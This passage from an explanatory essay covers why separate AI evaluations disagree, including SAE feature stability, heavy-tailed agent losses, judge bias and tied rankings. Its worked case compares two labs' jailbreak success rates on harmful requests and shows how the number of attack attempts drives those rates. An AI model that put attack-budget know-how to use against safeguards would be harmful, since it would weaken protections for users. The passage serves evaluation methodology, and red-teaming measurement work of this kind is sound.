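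They then increased the training data from 10 million tokens to 10 billion. The unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%. Two researchers who train their own SAEs should therefore agree more as they add data, up to a point where some disagreement remains but doesn't grow.

Unstable features seem to matter less than stable ones. Removing them did much less damage to the reconstruction, even when the researchers removed four times as many. They also tended to respond to surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

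Gerasimov and colleagues think that many unstable features are different descriptions of the same thing, just as one person could describe points on a map by how far north and east they are, and another by how far northeast and northwest. The unstable features in one SAE covered much the same region of GPT-2's internal space as those in another, although few of them matched individually. In an artificial example, the researchers placed 80 features in general positions and another 20 in a plane. New SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but recovered features in the plane only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the mechanism is possible, though it may not account for every unstable feature in a real model.

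Agreement between SAEs also depends on their design and size. An older type that uses a penalty instead of TopK had almost no unstable features, but its reconstructions were less accurate. When the research group EleutherAI trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features each on the same data, only 53% of the features matched, and the share was even lower for larger SAEs. EleutherAI concluded that SAEs seem to diverge with scale, but scale here means the number of features, not the amount of data.

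Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) report a more optimistic result in *Position*. They paired features from separately trained SAEs and found an average similarity of 0.80. This figure is not directly comparable with 53%, because it averages over all pairs instead of counting close matches, and because the researchers had chosen the settings that gave the highest consistency. Consistency rose steadily during training and was much higher for common features. Pairs that activated at most 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most active group.

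Song and colleagues also had a language model rate, from 1 to 10, how similar in meaning the descriptions of paired features were. Closely matched pairs scored 8.3 on average, and the worst-matched pairs scored 1.7. So two research teams would give similar names to most of the features their SAEs share and different names to the ones they don't.

Changing the training corpus seems to affect which features an SAE learns more than changing the random starting point does. Small SAEs for GPT-2 shared fewer features when one was trained on web pages and the other on simple children's stories than when they had different random starts.

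A stable name is not necessarily a meaningful one. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, the features could still get high description scores. As with the random directions in BERT, the descriptions could be convincing without a concept behind them. However, few of these features reappeared from one SAE to the next.

### What the top texts leave out

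The texts that activate a feature most strongly don't show which similar texts fail to activate it. A feature whose top ten texts are all harmful requests may still not activate on most harmful requests.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 texts that activated a feature, including the ten that activated it most strongly, and asked the model to write ten more like them. They defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of these new texts that activated it. Most features did well. But of 1,347 features with high description scores, 82 were activated by half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that were activated by a fifth or fewer.

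Flaws in the new texts don't explain the failures. People who didn't know where each text came from judged 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of texts that had activated it. Sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs, averaging 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. The study left out rare features, which removed 79% of the features in the million-feature SAEs, so these averages describe the easier cases.

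Low sensitivity can also make two evaluators disagree. Both might name a feature "harmful requests" after reading the texts that activate it most strongly. If one then tests the name on harmful requests that activate the feature and the other on harmful requests that don't, they will reach opposite conclusions about whether the name is right.

### Does sampling across the whole range help?

One reply is that researchers should stop relying on the top ten examples, and many already have. *DECODE* (2026) divides a feature's activating examples into four groups by strength and takes five from each. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines up to ten top examples with five from each quarter of the range. *FADE* (2025) samples from the 1,000 strongest examples to avoid outliers at the very top.

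Studying a group of the strongest texts, instead of only the strongest one, gives a stable description if the group is a fixed share of the collection, but not if it is a fixed number of texts. When the collection doubles, about half of the strongest 1,000 will be new, and the group as a whole moves further into the tail. New texts also enter the strongest quarter, but they are the same mixture of kinds as the old ones, so the description settles as an ordinary average would.

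The neuron's name then depends on which share the researcher picks. In the earlier example with common and rare texts, rare ones make up 1.2% of the strongest 1% of texts, 6% of the strongest 0.1%, and 89% of the strongest 0.001%. If one evaluator used the strongest 1% and another used the strongest 0.001%, each would get a steadier answer with more data, but they would name the neuron after different kinds of text.

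Sampling the whole range has a drawback too. In the same example, 20 texts spread evenly over the range would include a rare one only about 2% of the time. The evaluators would agree on a name based on common texts and miss what activates the neuron most. That might be acceptable for a general description of the neuron, but not for finding a rare and dangerous trigger.

Real features show a similar trade-off. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found that descriptions based on top examples were concise and specific but missed many weaker activations. Descriptions based on the whole range were too broad. According to the paper, scoring the descriptions on top examples alone would have hidden this.

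In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025), descriptions of neurons that respond to text scored 0.240 when based on top examples and 0.149 when based on random ones. But the test examples also came from each neuron's top 20, which favored the descriptions based on top examples.

A better remedy may be to give each neuron several names instead of one. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) gives a neuron a separate description for each range of activation. With enough data, an evaluator could then report that a neuron responds moderately to common texts and very strongly to a rare kind. A colleague who had looked at only one range could see why their names for the neuron differed.

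Even this wouldn't settle disagreements between evaluators who use different corpora. The BERT researchers also looked beyond the top ten. They divided each corpus into fifths by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one fifth to the next. In any one corpus, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% showed one in all four corpora. That is still far more than chance would produce, so some neurons do respond to something general, but most of the trends were absent from at least one corpus.

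## Where the explanations part and how to test between them

A 10-point gap between two evaluations looks the same whether it comes from luck, a lenient judge or extra attempts. The explanations differ in what they predict when the evaluators add data, exchange it or analyze it another way. Those predictions turn on five questions:

- Are both evaluators estimating one fixed quantity? If it depends on the number of attempts or the size of the sample, their results can move apart without anyone making an error.
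- Does that quantity have a finite variance? If not, the square-root law fails and a few extreme cases decide the average.
- Is one candidate truly ahead? If not, evaluators will keep naming different winners.
- Do both evaluators make the same errors? Shared errors cancel when they compare results, but different errors leave a gap that more data won't close.
- Does the tail contain the same kinds of case further out? If not, the strongest example can change in kind as the sample grows.

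### Plotting the gap against the amount of data

Evaluators can use data they already have to measure how the gap between their results changes with sample size. Each draws a random subsample from their own results, then repeatedly draws a smaller one from within the last, perhaps going from 1,000 items down to 50. They record the gap at each size, repeat the procedure a few hundred times, and plot the average gap against the number of items. If the gap changes as a power of the sample size, the plot is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and its slope is the exponent.

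Noise gives a slope of −1/2 on a log-log plot of the gap against the number of items, because quadrupling the items halves the gap. For averages of values with a tail index a between 1 and 2, the slope is 1/a − 1, which is flatter (−1/3 when a is 1.5). A difference in systematic error keeps the gap from shrinking to zero, so the line becomes flat. In an exact tie, the rate at which evaluators with fresh samples name different winners is also flat. A rising line means either that the quantity being measured changes with sample size, as a maximum can, or that the tail index is below 1 and the true average is infinite.

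Each evaluator should also plot how far the results from their subsamples fall from their full result. If noise or heavy tails explain the disagreement, this line will have the same slope as the line for the gap between evaluators. If the cause is systematic error, each evaluator's results will settle at the usual rate, much as accuracy did when Tiwari and colleagues subsampled their African-language tests, but the gap between evaluators will not close.

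Nagy, Wendler and Jentsch (2026), in *Resampling simplicial depth*, give a recipe for measuring the slope within one dataset. They developed it for a statistic that describes how central a point is in a cloud of data, but it works for any estimate whose error shrinks as a power of the sample size. An evaluator draws many subsamples of size M and a smaller one of size m inside each. If T(M) and T(m) are the median distances of these results from the full-data result, the error shrinks like n^(−g), where

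g = (ln T(m) − ln T(M)) / (ln M − ln m).

A subsample that contains much of the full data has to resemble it, so its results look too stable. With N = 10,000 items and subsamples of m = 1,000 and M = 5,000, pure noise gives a g of 0.68 instead of 0.5. For ordinary averages, Nagy and colleagues' correction replaces m with mN/(N − m) and M with MN/(N − M). The two sizes become 1,111 and 10,000, and g becomes 0.5.

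The plot of the gap between two evaluators has a related weakness. The line must end at the gap in their full data, whatever caused that gap, so flattening near that end is little evidence of a floor. If the full gap is three standard errors wide, the line starts to level off at about a tenth of the data, which is real evidence of one.

Slopes between −1/2 and zero are hard to interpret. At least three causes can produce a slope of about −0.4:

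- A systematic difference of 2 points between two evaluators of a model with 70% accuracy gives −0.41 between 100 and 500 items, because noise still hides most of the floor.
- A tail index of 1.7, which means infinite variance, also gives −0.41.
- A tail index of 3, which means finite variance, gives −0.42 over the first 100 observations, according to figures in Taleb (2018), *How Much Data Do You Need?*

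Taleb calculates that an average from this last distribution needs 543 observations to become as steady as an average of 30 from a bell curve. Finite variance therefore guarantees the square-root law only once the sample is large enough. Extending the plot to larger samples can separate the three cases. The line's slope flattens toward zero with systematic error, steepens toward −1/2 with finite variance, and stays constant with infinite variance. If every item scores 0 or 1, the evaluator can rule out heavy tails without a plot.

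### Comparing results at equal attempts

When an item counts as a success if any attempt succeeds, the score depends on the number of attempts per item. Suppose one evaluator makes one attempt per request and another makes 20. Adding requests will make both scores more stable but won't close the gap between them, and the same would happen if a biased judge had caused the gap. The remedy is to recalculate both scores at the same number of attempts, using the pass@k formula. If the gap disappears, the evaluators were measuring different quantities. Zhang and colleagues follow the same principle when they compare systems at equal prompt-search budgets.

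Nguyen and colleagues could apply this test to their graders without collecting new data, because they can calculate the gap at every number of attempts from 1 to 100 from their existing answers. If the two graders passed 5% and 0.7% of answers to every request, as suggested earlier, the gap would have peaked at about 63 points after some 45 attempts and would have been shrinking by the hundredth. If, for half the requests, Qwen3 could never pass any answer, the gap could instead have climbed to 50 points and stayed there.

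### Checking whether the variance exists

Some quantities, such as an agent's losses, have no ceiling. One clue to whether their average will settle at the usual rate is the largest observation's share of the total, which *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) plots as the sample grows. For independent values that are never negative, this share shrinks to zero if the true average is finite. The same is true of their squares, whose average is finite only if the variance is.

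For the purchasing agent whose losses have a tail index of 1.5, the largest loss's share of the total falls about tenfold between 1,000 runs and a million, which fits a finite average. But the squared losses add up to only about four times the largest square, on average, at both sizes. If the losses followed an exponential distribution, the largest square would make up about 3% of the sum of squares at 1,000 runs and 0.01% at a million.

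Extremes that come in clusters can make this test unreliable. Matsui, Mikosch and Wintenberger (2026), in *Moments for self-normalized partial sums*, studied such ratios for tail indices below 2 and found that clustering can give them infinite moments, which means they vary wildly. One bad scenario repeated 20 times might produce 20 huge losses, none of which dominates the total. An evaluator should add up the losses within each scenario before looking for the largest.

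The Hill estimator puts a number on the tail index. Sort the values from largest to smallest, X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, and choose how many of the top values, k, to treat as the tail. The estimate is

a = k / [ln(X₁/Xₖ₊₁) + ln(X₂/Xₖ₊₁) + … + ln(Xₖ/Xₖ₊₁)].

This works because, above any threshold in a power-law tail, the logarithm of a value divided by the threshold follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1/a. The formula estimates that average and takes its reciprocal. If the five largest losses are $90, $40, $30, $20 and $16, k = 2 makes $30 the threshold, so the logarithms sum to ln 3 + ln 1.33 = 1.39 and the estimate is 2/1.39, or 1.44. With k = 4, the threshold is $16 and the estimate is 1.14. Chance alone gives the estimate a standard error of about a/√k, so even with the top 100 values, a tail index of 1.5 has a margin of two standard errors of about 0.3 either way.

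A small k makes the estimate noisy, and a large k biases it by including values that aren't in the tail (*Regression estimator for the tail index*, 2017). Researchers therefore plot the estimate against k and look for a level stretch. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) did this for Starling 7B, a reward model, which scores another model's answers during training. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the plot suggested a tail index of about 5 at the highest scores, which would mean a finite variance. On 16,000 sequences written by a chat model, the plot never levelled off, and Kwa and colleagues concluded that the scores were probably light-tailed.

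The formula returns a positive number for any data, including data from a bell curve, so *Asymptotic Properties of the Partition Function and Applications in Tail Index Inference* (2013) warns against using such plots to establish that a tail is heavy. The plots can also make a tail look lighter than it is. In simulations with a true index of 1.95, *Levy-stable distributions revisited* found no k that gave the right answer, and even the estimate from the far tail was 2.07, which would wrongly imply a finite variance. *Monte Carlo-based tail exponent estimator* (2012) concluded from its simulations that the method made no sense even with 100,000 observations.

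McElroy and Politis (2007), in *Computer-intensive rate estimation, diverging statistics and scanning*, avoid choosing k. They calculate the average square of the first value, the first two, the first three and so on, and plot the log of each average against the log of the number of values. If the line has slope γ, the tail index is 2/(γ + 1). A slope of 1/3 gives an index of 1.5, and a flat line gives 2, the highest value this method is meant to detect. Because one ordering of the data gives a noisy answer, they repeat the calculation from different starting points and combine the results.

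*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) describes problems specific to AI evaluations. Zhou scored the toxicity of four open models' answers and estimated a parameter ξ, which equals 1/a for a heavy tail and is zero or negative for a light one. Disturbing one model's inputs seemed to raise ξ by 0.28 with 2,000 prompts, but the difference was only 0.009 with 30,000. The large values of ξ were also misleading, because the toxicity scores ran from 0 to 1 and many piled up near the top. After a transformation that removed the ceiling, the tails looked light. One pair of models still appeared to differ significantly at one of five cutoffs for the tail, but not at neighboring cutoffs.

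Such comparisons need large samples. By Zhou's formula for the minimum sample size, if the top 5% of values count as the tail, detecting a difference of 0.1 in ξ between two light-tailed systems takes at least 31,400 prompts for each. By the same formula, distinguishing a system with a tail index of 1.5 from one with an index of 2 would take about 28,000 runs of each. The experiment to run would test a trading or purchasing agent on that scale and publish every loss. Until such a test exists, an evaluator should trust a diagnosis of heavy tails only when the slope, the largest share and the tail index all support it.

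Valid error bars are possible even when the variance is infinite. *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing* (2026) proves that suitably scaled subsamples can approximate the spread of an average when the tail index is between 1 and 2.

### Picking winners from random halves

To check whether a model is truly ahead, an evaluator can split the questions at random into two halves, pick the best model on each half, and repeat with new splits. If the best model often differs between the two halves, the lead is doubtful.

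When two models are compared on each half of the evaluation data, the lead in one half is above the overall lead by exactly as much as the lead in the other half is below it. A different model leads in each half only when this deviation is larger than the overall lead. The share of splits where this happens is therefore about equal to the lead's two-sided p-value, the probability that two equal models would show a lead at least this large by chance. The halves disagree in 73% of splits when the overall lead is 0.35 standard errors, and in 0.05% when it is 3.5.

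When two models are exactly tied, the share in any one dataset is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0% to 100%, and it averages 50% only across many such pairs. Telling a tie from a small lead requires fresh data, divided into separate blocks of increasing size. Larger blocks will agree more often on which model is better if one is ahead, but not if the two are tied. Chatbot Arena could settle the question for its top two models by running this test on new votes, all cast within the same few weeks.

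Splitting the data into random halves is more useful when there are many candidates or the selection rule is complicated, because the evaluator can rerun the whole selection on each half. When the selection picks the text that activates a neuron most strongly, the two halves can never produce the same text, so the evaluator has to compare the kind of text each half produces. For rankings based on votes, the deletion test by Huang and colleagues is a useful addition because it shows how few votes a lead depends on. It took them less than three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes.

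### Swapping judges and items

If two evaluators use different judges and different questions, each can also grade the answers the other collected. That gives four scores, one for each combination of judge and question set. If the scores change with the judge, the judges are causing the gap, and if they change with the question set, the evaluators sampled from different pools.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows why more questions can't replace the swap. It treats a score as a sum of effects from the system, the question, the judge and their combinations. One of these is a judge's tendency to favor particular systems. If its standard deviation is σ and an evaluator uses J judges, then even with unlimited questions the smallest difference between two systems that counts as significant is

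1.96 × √(2σ²/J).

When σ is 2 points, this is 5.5 points for one judge and 2.8 points for four. In the paper, each judge grades every answer three times, because an evaluator with only one grade can't separate the judge's usual grade for an answer from random variation.

Which errors matter depends on what the evaluators disagree about. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners, separates errors that change the ranking from those that raise or lower every score equally. A judge that is equally strict with every model may not change the ranking, but it can still push a model over a fixed limit on its failure rate. Messing adds that the effects of deliberate choices, such as the scoring method, shrink only if evaluators average over different choices.

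A swap can't detect an error that both judges make. To detect one, the evaluators need answers whose correct grades they know. The decisive experiment would have several judges grade several systems on more than one pool of questions, each with an answer key. Fiedler's comparison of judges on MMLU-Pro had an answer key but wasn't designed to compare two evaluators' question pools.

### Looking further into the tail

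An evaluator can test whether the kinds of cases change with severity by comparing the most severe 10%, 1% and 0.1%. If the mix of kinds is the same at each level, a larger sample will find more severe examples of the same kinds. If the mix changes, two evaluators may describe the worst cases differently because one has seen more severe cases than the other.

In *ERRORQUAKE*, Jason Wang (2026) graded 21 open models' answers to 10,000 factual questions on a severity scale from 0 to 4. Retrieval errors made up 71% of the mild errors, while fabrication was the most common severe error, at 39%. Part of that shift comes from the scale itself, which defines its top scores as fabrication.

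The conclusions also depended on where the tail began. When the cutoff was chosen separately for each model, larger models had heavier tails (a correlation of −0.56 between size and the steepness of the tail), but with a fixed cutoff of 1.5 they had lighter tails (+0.84). The number of model pairs with similar accuracy but clearly different tails also depended on the rule for combining two judges' scores, ranging from 7 to 58 across four alternative rules.

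None of this shows how the worst cases change as a sample grows. A nine-level scale is too coarse to measure this, because once a sample contains a few 4s, more data can't produce a worse score. Neurons are better suited because their activations rarely tie, so researchers should run the missing experiment on how sample size affects neuron names. The people naming each neuron shouldn't know how many texts its examples came from.

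### What each cause predicts

| Cause | Gap as the number of items grows | Test that identifies it | Kind of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Slope of −1/2 | More items close the gap | Temporary |
| Different systematic errors | Flat | The gap follows the judge or question pool in a swap | Persistent, and newly visible as error bars shrink |
| At-least-once scoring over more attempts | Flat, but changes with attempts | Equal attempts remove a gap that comes from unequal attempts | Growing at first, and temporary if every item can succeed |
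| Average with a tail index of 1 to 2 | Slope of 1/a − 1, between −1/2 and 0 | The largest square's share doesn't shrink | Temporary, but slow to fade |
| Average with a tail index below 1 | Slope of 1/a − 1, above 0 | The largest value's share doesn't shrink | Growing |
| Maximum of a power-law tail | Slope of 1/a | The ratio of the two maxima doesn't settle | Growing |
| Exact tie | Slope of −1/2 for scores, flat for verdicts | Larger fresh blocks agree no more often | Persistent |
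| Near-tie | Slope of −1/2 for scores, slow fall for verdicts | Larger fresh blocks agree more often | Temporary |
| New strongest examples | Top texts differ at every size | Random halves produce different kinds of text | Persistent for texts, temporary for kinds but may recur |
| Different readings of the same evidence | Beliefs can move apart | The disagreement survives when both use the same data | Growing |

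### A worked case

Suppose two laboratories, North and South, test the same model on separate sets of 1,000 harmful requests. North reports a success rate of 6% and South reports 49%.

Plotting the gap against the number of requests shows that it stays at about 43 points from 50 requests to 500. That rules out noise, and the 0-or-1 scoring rules out heavy tails. The flat line is consistent with both remaining explanations, systematic error and unequal attempts.

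North made one attempt per request and South made 20. When South recalculates its score for a single attempt, it gets 9%, which reduces the gap between the laboratories from 43 points to 3. The remaining gap is about 3.6 standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it, and the laboratories swap judges. The table shows the single-attempt rates.

| | North's judge | South's judge |
|---|---|---|
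| North's requests | 6.0% | 8.7% |
| South's requests | 6.3% | 9.0% |

Changing the judge moves the rate by 2.7 points on either set of requests, and changing the requests moves it by 0.3 points. Unequal attempts therefore explain 40 points of the original gap and the judges explain 2.7. The remaining 0.3 is well within chance variation.

The judges' disagreement also depends on the number of attempts. Suppose that for half of South's requests, neither judge ever passes an answer. On the other half, South's judge passes 18% of answers and North's passes 12.6%. The gap between the judges is then 2.7 points at one attempt, 7.0 at five, 2.4 at 20 and close to zero at 100. Adding attempts therefore eventually removes the disagreement, while adding requests does not.

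The order of the tests matters. If the laboratories had swapped judges while still using different numbers of attempts, they would have seen a small effect and might have attributed the rest of the disagreement to the requests. People also have to label a random sample of the answers to find out which judge is right, because the swap doesn't show that.

### What the tests can miss

Subsampling only reuses the data an evaluator already has, so with n runs it can't reveal events much rarer than one in n. Suppose an agent that usually loses a few dollars has a one-in-100,000 chance per run of spending $1 million by mistake. That adds $10 to its average loss. An evaluator with 10,000 runs has a 90% chance of never seeing this, and the slope, the largest share and the tail index will then show no sign of the risk. Forecasts from small samples can cover rarer events only by assuming a shape for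 the tail.

Errors with different causes can also cancel out. For example, a lenient judge and an easier set of answers may offset a model's bad luck, so that evaluators agree for the wrong reasons. People rarely run diagnostic tests on results that agree, so such errors are probably more common than published disputes suggest.

### What the cures cost

An evaluator can make a heavy-tailed average settle by trimming the most extreme values. For the agent with a tail index of 1.5, leaving out the worst 1% of runs lowers the true average loss from $3.00 to $2.38. Two evaluators would soon agree on $2.38, but that figure excludes the largest losses, which are often the reason for a safety test. Zhou's advice to report the average, the average of the worst tenth and the tail index together is safer, although the average of the worst tenth will settle more slowly than the trimmed average.

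Reporting nearly equal models as tied prevents false claims about which is best, but it doesn't tell people which model to choose. The overlapping-intervals rule is also too cautious. With 1,000 separate questions for each model and accuracy around 70%, two models 5 points apart would have overlapping intervals, but a direct test of the difference would separate them because it is 2.4 standard errors. If models remain tied, a buyer can choose on price or speed and expect to lose little accuracy.

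Fixing the number of attempts makes scores comparable but doesn't measure safety at any other number. With a standard of ten attempts, systems A and B from the earlier example would appear about equally safe, although B is far weaker against an attacker who makes 100. Publishing the whole curve avoids this problem up to the largest number of attempts the evaluator can run, but a determined attacker may be able to make more.
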